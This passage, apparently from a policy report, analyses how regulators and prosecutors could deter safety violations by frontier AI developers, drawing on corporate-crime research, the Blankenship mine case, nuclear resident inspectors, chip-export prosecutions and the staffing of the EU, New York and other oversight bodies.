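AI companies have few unions, but their engineers are hard to replace. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave after the board dismissed Sam Altman, and the board reinstated him. That shows how much leverage the staff have, though they didn't use it to demand safer models. The big developers are also constantly in the news, so one more press release would probably matter less to them than to a roofing firm in a small town.

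A fine has an advantage over a referral as a deterrent, because other companies learn nothing from a referral that stays confidential. A regulator that refers a case should therefore publish what it fairly can about the violation, such as an order to fix the problem, without suggesting that anyone is guilty of a crime.

### Environmental enforcement

Pollution studies also find that firms respond to penalties against their neighbours. A 2005 study of water pollution by American pulp and paper mills, by the economists Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward, found that one additional fine cut the violation rate across the state by about two-thirds in the following year. Almost all of the effect came from the regulator's reputation for being willing to fine. Warnings without fines had no detectable effect.

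Pollution at Chinese coal plants rebounded after Beijing's inspectors left, which suggests that firms respond to the enforcement they currently expect. The reputation gained from a single prosecution would therefore probably fade without further enforcement.

### Reviews of corporate crime research

Reviews that pool many studies are less encouraging. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) combined 80 results from 58 studies of laws, punishments and regulation. Regulation, such as inspections, was the only strategy that significantly reduced offending by companies when used alone, and it did not do so in every type of study. Combining several strategies consistently reduced offending by both companies and individuals.

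*Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) is a longer review with more detail on punishment. It covered environmental, financial and safety violations, among others, and found no consistent effect from punitive sanctions. The US Justice Department's evidence website, CrimeSolutions, rates corporate crime deterrence strategies "Ineffective", largely because of that review.

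That label is too strong. The review measures effects as correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. For punishment of companies, the average across ten studies was 0.083, with a plausible range from –0.02 to 0.18. For combined strategies it was 0.114, with a range from 0.01 to 0.22. Only the second result is statistically significant, but the two estimates are close and their ranges overlap almost entirely. Both effects are probably small, and the studies don't establish that they differ.

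Some of the effect may also come from poor research. Simpson and colleagues found that older studies, and those that did not control for other influences, tended to report stronger deterrence. A handbook chapter with the same title, *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (2021), concluded that passing new laws does not deter by itself, that arrest and prison deter inconsistently, and that fines deter only briefly and only when they are very high. SB 53's fines are not very high for a large developer.

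Very few of these studies isolate criminal prosecution, and none concerns frontier developers. Buell (2024) points out in *The Limits of Individual Prosecutions in Deterring Corporate Fraud* that the basic obstacle is that nobody can observe how much corporate crime takes place. If fraud convictions double, the cause may be more fraud or better policing. Injuries are much easier to count, which is largely why the best studies concern inspections. Frontier AI is also hard to study because it has only a handful of companies, far too few for a comparison group of 409.

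### The Blankenship case

One visible prosecution might still change an industry in a way that pooled studies would miss. Supporters of criminal liability often cite the prosecution of Don Blankenship, who ran Massey Energy when its Upper Big Branch mine exploded.

At trial, a former president of the Massey subsidiary that ran the mine testified that paying the fines was cheaper than preventing the violations (The Nation, *Coal Baron Don Blankenship Is Convicted of Conspiracy*). This is the calculation Becker describes. In December 2015 the jury convicted Blankenship of conspiring to wilfully violate mine safety standards, a misdemeanor, and acquitted him of the more serious charges. The judge imposed the maximum sentence of one year in prison and a $250,000 fine (PBS, *Ex-coal chief gets one year prison term for mine explosion*, 2016). An appeals court upheld the conviction in January 2017,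 rejecting the argument that repeated violations were just the result of hard choices between production and safety (Insurance Journal, *Court Upholds Blankenship Conviction Over Fatal West Virginia Mine Blast*, 2017).

Prosecutors could build a case against Blankenship largely because his management style created a paper trail that few chief executives leave. Fortune (2015) reported that he demanded production reports from the mine every half hour, and that staff faxed them to his home on nights and weekends. A chief executive who studied the case might pay closer attention to safety, or might ask for fewer reports to avoid leaving evidence.

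A law professor told Fortune that the verdict would warn mine managers not to put profits above safety. Deaths in American coal mines fell from 12 in 2015 to 8 in 2016, the year of the sentence, and rose to 15 in 2017. These numbers are too small to show whether the verdict had an effect, and coal production also fell in 2016 and rose the next year, which could partly explain the changes.

After leaving prison, Blankenship asked President Trump to resist harsher criminal penalties for coal executives and to re-examine the federal investigation of the disaster, according to Claims Journal's *Massey CEO Who Served Jail Time Asks Trump to Resist Punishing Coal* (2017). He ran for the Senate in 2018 and lost in the Republican primary.

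### Prison for executives

The main argument for prosecuting executives is that a company can't go to prison. Massey's managers could treat fines as a cost of mining coal because the fines came out of the company's money. Buell, a law professor at Duke who is sceptical about relying on such prosecutions, concedes that executives surely fear prison more than even severe penalties on their employer.

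But the threat of prosecution deters less when conviction is unlikely, as it is in large companies. Buell examined 60 criminal cases over mortgage securities and the manipulation of interest rates and currencies, and found that only 13 ended in prison sentences. These were among the government's most important cases, and they had skilled, well-resourced prosecutors. Buell counted just one prison sentence from more than a dozen cases over BP, Volkswagen, General Motors and Boeing. That count looks slightly low, since American courts sent two Volkswagen employees to prison in 2017, James Liang for 40 months and Oliver Schmidt for seven years. Prison sentences would still be rare if these were included.

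These cases fail partly because prosecutors usually have to start with junior staff, whose messages and actions are easiest to prove, and hope to work upwards. Jurors then see the trader or engineer on trial as someone who was doing their job, or as a scapegoat for the bosses. An AI case could easily go the same way, because an engineer who switched off a monitor leaves a record of it, while the executive who set the launch date may leave nothing incriminating.

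Gary May, the superintendent of the Upper Big Branch mine, pleaded guilty to conspiring to obstruct federal inspectors and got 21 months in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Former Upper Big Branch Mine Superintendent Sentenced To Prison*. That was nine months more than the chief executive got, because Congress had set a heavier penalty for obstructing an inspection than for conspiring to break the safety rules.

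When responsibility is scattered, the law can require a named executive to sign the company's reports. Since 2002, American chief executives have had to certify their companies' financial reports personally, and knowingly certifying a false one is a crime. A similar rule for AI safety reports would stop executives from saying they never saw the reports, but it wouldn't guarantee convictions. In 2005 a jury acquitted Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, the first chief executive charged under the 2002 law.

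Personal liability can also make people too cautious. Becker did not aim to prevent every offence, because preventing the last few can cost more than the harm they do. In AI, people may stop doing useful things that might look bad later. For example, a developer afraid of prosecution might run fewer tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face intrusion, or keep fewer notes on them, and the public would then know less about dangerous models. A narrow offence, such as knowingly giving officials false test results, carries much less of this risk than a broad one, such as reckless development.

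Competition may be the biggest obstacle to deterring executives with prison. Suppose a chief executive owns 2 percent of a company, and releasing a model a month early would add $1 billion to its value, earning the executive $20 million. If the chance of prison were one in 100, the threat would outweigh the gain only for someone who would pay more than $2 billion to avoid prison. At one in five, the figure falls to $100 million, which some very rich people might well pay. This invented example leaves out conscience, reputation and the executive's own fear of a disaster. It also leaves out optimism, which could weaken deterrence. Buell cites interviews with convicted executives whose accounts fit the theory that people underestimate their own risk.

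The threat of prosecution probably works better on others in the company than on the person with billions at stake. The lawyer who reviews a safety filing and the manager who signs it gain little from an early release and could lose their careers over a false statement. Either can refuse to send the filing until someone corrects it. An order blocking the release would probably deter the person with billions at stake more than a small chance of prison, because it takes away the gain.

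## What capacity an AI oversight body would need

If a legislature wanted one in four serious violations by AI developers to end in a criminal conviction, working backwards from that target would show how many cases an oversight body could lose at each stage and still meet it. The target is only an illustration, since no study supports that exact number.

### Working backwards from one in four

A violation ends in a conviction only if the oversight body detects it, the body refers it, a prosecutor accepts it and the prosecution succeeds. The overall chance of conviction is the product of the rates at these four stages. Prosecutors accepted 43 percent of OSHA's referrals. Nobody has published a success rate for the accepted cases, so this estimate assumes a generous 90 percent. About 39 percent of referrals would then end in a conviction. For 25 percent of all serious violations to end in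 a conviction, the body would have to detect and refer 65 percent of them. If the detection and referral rates were equal, each would have to be about 80 percent.

OSHA referred 9.6 percent of the deadly wilful violations it found to prosecutors. At that referral rate, an AI oversight body would get convictions in less than 4 percent of cases even if it detected every violation.

The table starts from OSHA's rates and a guess that the body detects half of all violations. In each later row, one stage is perfect and the others are unchanged.

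| Change | Chance that a serious violation ends in a conviction |
|---|---|
| None | 1.9% |
| The body detects every violation | 3.7% |
| The body refers every violation it detects | 19% |
| Prosecutors accept every referral | 4.3% |
| Every accepted case succeeds | 2.1% |

Referring every detected violation would help most, because OSHA lost most of its cases at that stage, but it would still not be enough to meet the 25 percent target. A body that detects half of all violations would meet it if it referred 80 percent of those and prosecutors accepted 70 percent of the referrals.

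The share of violations the body detects also limits the share that can end in conviction. If it finds one violation in five, at most 20 percent can end in conviction, however well it handles the cases it finds. The detection rate for AI violations may be low because developers hold most of the evidence, and nobody can measure that rate directly.

The share of violations the body must detect and refer depends heavily on the assumptions. Prosecutors accept about 52 percent of suspects across all federal regulatory crimes, and at that rate the body would need to detect and refer only 53 percent of violations. If acceptance were 43 percent and only 60 percent of accepted cases succeeded, it would need 97 percent. The rates also affect each other, because a body that refers everything will send weaker files. If acceptance fell from 43 to 30 percent as a result, the 19 percent in the table would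 drop to 13.5.

All of this applies only to violations that are crimes. A developer that skips a promised test and doesn't lie about it cannot be convicted, however many people the body employs.

### Inspectors who stay on site

Nuclear power is probably the closest model for AI, because the United States has only about 54 nuclear plant sites, all large and highly technical. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has long based at least two resident inspectors at each one. Federal rules give them the same access as plant employees and forbid staff to announce an inspector's arrival unless the inspector asks them to. That rule targets the kind of warning that guards gave at the Upper Big Branch mine. Inspectors can stay at one site for at most seven years, so that they don't grow too close to the people they watch.

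Resident inspectors can still miss things. They were working at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio while leaking acid ate into the lid of its reactor. In 2001 the NRC asked the plant's owner to check the reactor for cracks by the end of the year. The company wanted more time and assured the NRC that its earlier inspections had been thorough, and the NRC let the plant run until February. In March 2002, workers found that the acid had eaten a football-sized hole into the lid, leaving a steel lining less than half an inch thick.

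The NRC did have the company's letters. In 2006 the company admitted that employees had knowingly misled the commission, and it paid $28 million under a deferred prosecution agreement. Juries later convicted two men over the false statements, though neither went to prison. The NRC's own civil fine had been $5.45 million.

Mine inspectors visit periodically instead of being stationed on site. They must inspect every underground mine in full at least four times a year and every surface mine at least twice, and they need neither a warrant nor an appointment. The Supreme Court upheld these warrantless inspections in *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), partly because the statute set a regular schedule. It might not allow the same for AI labs, because in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) it said it had recognised only four industries as closely regulated enough for such searches: alcohol, guns, mining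 and car scrapyards. An American legislature that wanted surprise inspections of AI labs should therefore give inspectors a quick way to get a warrant when a company refuses entry.

An AI inspector would need an account on the company's systems more than a desk in its offices. Narayan (2026) points out in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that frontier labs often run more advanced models internally than they sell, sometimes with fewer safeguards. An inspector who could read those models' logs, the internal incident channel and the approvals for each release would see most of what matters. Each extra account would also give thieves another way to reach the company's secrets, but read-only access on machines the company controls would limit that risk.

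### The 200 agents Congress required

The EPA shows what happens when a legislature sets a staffing minimum and doesn't enforce it. The Pollution Prosecution Act of 1990 requires the agency to employ at least 200 criminal investigators. In 2007 it had 174, and one of its own senior lawyers wrote in a memo that it was breaking the law, according to the Associated Press' *Fewer EPA investigators — and investigations*. *EPA hires additional criminal investigators but advocates call for more*, by the watchdog group Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER), gives 175 for 2012 and 154 for 2015. Under President Biden the number was 161, according to the safety association NASP. The newest figure is 140, which the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The EPA Can’t Stop Polluters When the Trump Administration Cuts Enforcement Staff* takes from PEER.

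The EPA's criminal enforcement budget rose by nearly 25 percent in the three years to 2007, to $48 million, but the number of agents fell. The same could easily happen under an AI law that funds "enforcement" in general, so the law should specify which posts the money is for.

Fewer agents have usually meant fewer cases. Reilly (2017), in *EPA*, reported that the numbers of agents, criminal cases and successful prosecutions had all declined since 2003. Some of that decline may reflect administrations that wanted fewer agents, cases and prosecutions.

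These figures also give a rough measure of how many cases an agent can open in a year. In fiscal 2014, the EPA opened 271 criminal cases with between 154 and 175 agents, or more than 1.5 per agent. In 2023, it opened 199, or about 1.2 per agent if it still had about 160 agents.

An agent needs other people to build a case. EPA's *Criminal Enforcement Overview* lists forensic scientists, technicians and lawyers alongside the agents, and a service for recovering evidence from computers. With that support included, the 2007 budget works out to about $276,000 per agent, or roughly $440,000 in today's money.

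### Export control and the chip smugglers

One US agency already brings criminal cases about AI, although they concern hardware. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security controls exports of advanced chips, and its own special agents can make arrests and carry out searches. In 2024 it had fewer than 200 agents to police all American exports.

In August 2025, federal prosecutors in California charged two people with shipping Nvidia's AI chips to China without a licence. In November, federal prosecutors in Florida charged four people with sending chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. In December, the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of chips, some of which had passed through a warehouse where workers replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company. In March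 2026, prosecutors in Manhattan charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two others over servers diverted to China.

That is four criminal cases in eight months, compared with one against an AI company over safety reporting since 2023. The agents are only part of the reason. Wilfully exporting a controlled chip without a licence is a crime even if nobody is hurt, with a maximum sentence of 20 years in prison. Smuggling also leaves invoices, shipping records and false labels, and the labels are good evidence of what the smugglers knew. Since 2023, a joint strike force has paired export agents with federal prosecutors in more than a dozen cities, so a prosecutor often knows the case before any formal referral.

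Political decisions can undercut even a well-equipped agency. On the day the Justice Department announced the Texas guilty pleas, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell one of the two chip models in that case to approved customers in China.

### What the AI oversight bodies have now

| Body | People and money | Can it punish? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | More than 140 staff, 71 of them in its two enforcement units | Fines of up to 3% of turnover; can order a model off the market |
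| New York's DIGIT office | First full-time hire in September 2026; developers pay its costs | Only for registration and payment failures |
| New York attorney general's ASSET unit | Head named in November 2026; still hiring | Civil suits |
| UK AI Security Institute | Began with £100 million | No |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Draft bill would authorise $100 million a year | No |
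| Cyberspace Administration of China | Publishes no headcount for AI | Orders, fines and removal of apps |

The EU's AI Office is the largest body with power to punish frontier developers, but most of its staff do other work. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) gives an official count of more than 40 people in its safety unit, while *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives 36. *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (Politis) gives a total of 71, which includes the regulation and compliance unit, and expects about 40 more posts to open during 2027. *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026) probably counts the same posts as 38 additional people, which suggests that most of them had not started when the office's powers took effect in August.

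The EU AI Office has stronger legal powers than staffing. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers that build on each other. The office can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, with access that may include the source code, and require a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. None of these powers lets officials search a company's premises. The office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after it got these powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

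The EU's AI Office has help from a panel of 60 independent scientists and its lead scientific adviser, Oxford professor Alessandro Abate, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. But the New York Times found that limits on staff and money had hampered enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The think tank Pour Demain wants at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, Christoph reports.

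Hiring staff may be harder than funding them. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported in 2025 that the office had €46.5 million, less than half of the British institute's starting budget, and that at least two of the office's staff had left for the institute. The British government had freed the institute from much of the usual bureaucracy.

New York has split the work between two offices. DIGIT, in the Department of Financial Services, handles registration and incident reports. Its first full-time employee is Marc Gilman, a former head of compliance at an AI security company (Spangler 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The attorney general's AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency Unit, or ASSET, will bring the lawsuits. The unit will also cover privacy, cybersecurity, online scams, chatbots for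 children and AI-made intimate images, and will lend technical expertise to the rest of the office (StateScoop 2026, *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement*). Because it covers so much, it can spend only part of its time on frontier developers. Its head, Cristy Phillips, was still hiring in November (Ward 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

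DIGIT's funding is the best feature of the New York system. The *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires large developers to cover the full cost of running the office, with each paying a proportional share. The NRC similarly recovers most of its budget from the companies it regulates. A hostile legislature could still cap the office's spending, but it couldn't give a lack of money as the reason.

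Other states have less. In a November 2026 survey cited by StateScoop, 56 percent of state technology officials had no dedicated AI budget and 75 percent called staffing a major problem. Those officials mostly manage their governments' own use of AI, so the survey is weak evidence about enforcement against developers, but a state that can't staff that work is unlikely to have people to spare for enforcement.

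The British and American testing institutes have technical skill that enforcers lack, but they have no enforcement powers and rely on developers to give them access voluntarily. If the institutes began passing their findings to prosecutors, developers might withdraw that access, just as pilots would stop reporting mistakes to NASA if NASA could suspend their licences. Enforcers can safely borrow the institutes' test methods and some of their staff, but they should collect their own evidence.

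China's internet regulator, by contrast, has wide reach. Its offices across the country summoned about 11,000 websites and platforms in 2024 and warned or fined about 4,000. It also makes chatbot companies pass a security assessment before launch, and had registered 346 generative AI services by March 2025. But it is mainly concerned with illegal content, which officials can see by using the product. Its record is little evidence of whether it could discover that a developer had hidden a dangerous test result.

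### An office of about sixty people

The staff needed to meet the illustrative target depends partly on how many crimes developers commit. If ten large developers each committed one serious crime every two years, there would be five a year. This rate is invented and probably pessimistic. To meet the target, the office would need about five convictions every four years, and it might have to detect three of the five crimes each year.

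At the EPA's pace, two or three agents could handle three new cases a year. But AI cases involve thousands of long transcripts and staff who each know a small part of what happened. If each case takes five times as much work, the office would need about ten investigators, and detection would take many more people.

| Job | People | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Resident inspectors | 20 | The NRC's minimum of two at each of ten developers |
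| Engineers who test models and analyse logs | 15 | A guess |
| Criminal investigators | 10 | Three cases a year, each five times the EPA's average |
| Lawyers, two of them lent to prosecutors | 8 | A guess |
| Staff for reports, tips and records | 5 | A guess |
| Total | 58 | |

At the EPA's cost per agent, the office would need about $26 million a year. Good AI engineers cost more than pollution scientists, so a realistic budget might be $35 million. Ten developers with annual revenue above $500 million each could cover the $26 million with at most about half a percent of that revenue, which would be a negligible expense for the larger ones.

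The EU's two enforcement units already have more people than this, but they also have more to do, including enforcing the rules on banned practices and on labelling AI-generated content. All of their powers are administrative. The AI Office's main weakness as a source of criminal cases is therefore that it has no route to a prosecutor, which more staff wouldn't fix.

California, New York and Illinois will mostly oversee the same companies, so three separate offices of sixty people would waste a lot of money. Narayan suggests that states could share confidential safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use, without passing a new law. A shared inspection team would be a natural next step, and each attorney general could act on its findings. Setting up the team would take more legal work than Narayan's plan, because SB 53 limits who may receive California's incident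 reports.

### Ranking the measures

Several of the most useful changes cost almost nothing. The table runs from cheapest to most expensive, with costs from the staffing estimate above.

| Measure | Yearly cost to the office | Where it would save cases |
|---|---|---|
| Written referral criteria | Almost nothing | Possible crimes that end in a fine |
| Published counts of referrals and refusals | Almost nothing | The same, by exposing the pattern |
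| Deadlines | Almost nothing | Files that wait while evidence expires |
| A duty on developers to keep logs | Little; developers pay for storage | Refusals for weak evidence |
| A named prosecutor and two lent lawyers | $1 million | Refusals for lack of time or expertise |
| Ten criminal investigators | $4 million | Refusals and failed prosecutions |
| Access to logs and internal models, with 15 engineers | $7 million | Violations that nobody detects |
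| Twenty resident inspectors | $9 million | Violations that nobody detects |

Referral criteria should name the facts that call for a referral, such as a knowingly false filing or deleted logs. When a case meets one of these criteria but ends in a fine instead of a referral, an official should have to sign a written explanation. Under this rule, OSHA could still have declined to refer the 2002 trench death, but an official would have had to explain why a second death, after the employer had broken a promise, did not warrant referral.

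The office should publish how many suspected crimes it found, how many it referred, and how many referrals prosecutors refused and why. With two or three cases a year, readers could guess which company each number referred to, so the office may have to withhold a year's figures until the investigations end. It should also publish how often it relabelled a violation, as OSHA relabelled its wilful cases.

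Deadlines should run from the day the incident report or tip arrives, which would avoid the loophole in China's rules. Thirty days to decide whether the facts might be a crime would be tight but possible, since the oversight body would only be deciding whether to call a prosecutor. An agreement could then commit the prosecutor's office to give a first answer within 90 days.

Developers should have to keep the logs of agents in testing for at least a year, and test results and release approvals for five years, the usual time limit for federal charges. New York's act has a five-year rule, but it covers only the passages a company redacts from documents it publishes.

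The named prosecutor should come from an office that can charge the likely crimes. In New York, that could be the attorney general, if the Department of Financial Services formally asks for a prosecution. A district attorney would be the second choice. In the EU, it would have to be a national prosecutor in each country where a large developer has its main European office. Naming someone only helps if that person has time for the work, so the agreement should state how much time they will have.

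Access to internal models and logs costs more because the oversight body needs staff to review them. Without engineers, an office with full access could miss evidence of a violation, as the SEC missed evidence of Madoff's fraud.

Ranking the measures by the losses they would prevent gives a different order. The next table adds them in groups, starting from OSHA's rates and a guess that the office detects 30 percent of violations. It assumes throughout that 90 percent of accepted cases succeed. The sizes of the improvements are also guesses.

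| Stage of reform | Detected | Referred | Accepted | Chance of conviction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSHA's rates | 30% | 9.6% | 43% | 1.1% |
| Add criteria, counts and deadlines | 30% | 70% | 43% | 8.1% |
| Add log-keeping, the prosecutor, lent lawyers and investigators | 30% | 70% | 65% | 12.3% |
| Add access and resident inspectors | 60% | 70% | 65% | 24.6% |

The nearly free measures multiply the chance of conviction by seven, but the guess behind that row is the most doubtful, since China's deadlines achieved little on their own. If the new rules only tripled the referral rate, to about 30 percent, the final row would be about 10 percent. Still, the measures cost so little that an office should adopt them in its first month, before its staff settle into other habits.

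Access and resident inspectors double the chance but cost $16 million, which makes them the worst value on this measure. However, they are the only items on the list that raise the maximum chance, and regulators also need them for every other kind of enforcement.

### Would the money do more elsewhere?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still say that a criminal programme is a poor use of money. An office that detects 30 percent of violations and wins a civil penalty in 80 percent of those would punish 24 percent of violations, close to the target, without a prosecutor or any need to prove what anyone knew. If the maximum penalty were 3 percent of revenue, a developer with $10 billion in revenue would face an expected loss of up to $72 million per violation. Under California's $1 million cap, the expected loss is at most $240,000, and raising the cap would cost the state nothing.

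This is right about deterring companies, and a legislature that can make only one change should raise the civil penalties. But fines do little to deter a manager who signs a false report, and an agency needs staff to impose them. Bogardus (2026) reported in *Watchdog warns of ‘collapse’ in environmental enforcement* that the EPA's civil cases were collapsing as the administration cut the agency's headcount.

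The cost argument is also weaker than it looks. Only the ten investigators and the two lent lawyers would work mainly on criminal cases, and they account for about $5 million of the $26 million budget. The office would need its inspectors, engineers and other lawyers just as much if it never referred a case to prosecutors.

Licensing is easier to justify than fines where a first violation could be catastrophic, because a regulator can stop a dangerous release before it happens. But it is expensive: the NRC spends more than $900 million a year, though not only on power plants. A licensing body also relies on what applicants tell it. The NRC had licensed the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, had two inspectors assigned to it and had the power to shut it down, but let it keep running because the company misled the agency. Licensing would be easier to cheat without the threat of prosecution for lying.

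A licensing requirement would also make prosecution easier. The chip cases moved quickly partly because the crime was exporting without a licence, which is far simpler to prove than reckless development. Prosecutors would have a similarly simple case against a developer that released a model after a regulator had refused it permission.

Outside audits cost the state little, since developers pay for them, and they should raise the detection rate. They would help more if auditors had to report what they found. American law already requires this of the accountants who audit public companies. If an accountant finds a serious illegal act that the company's managers don't deal with and reports it to the board, the board has one business day to tell the SEC. If the board doesn't, the accountant must. Illinois could add a similar duty for its AI auditors before their work begins in 2028.

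A small office should adopt the referral criteria, require developers to keep their logs, and sign an agreement with a prosecutor's office that already has investigators, rather than try to build all of this itself. In an office of five people, a criminal investigator would make up a fifth of the staff and might wait years for a case.
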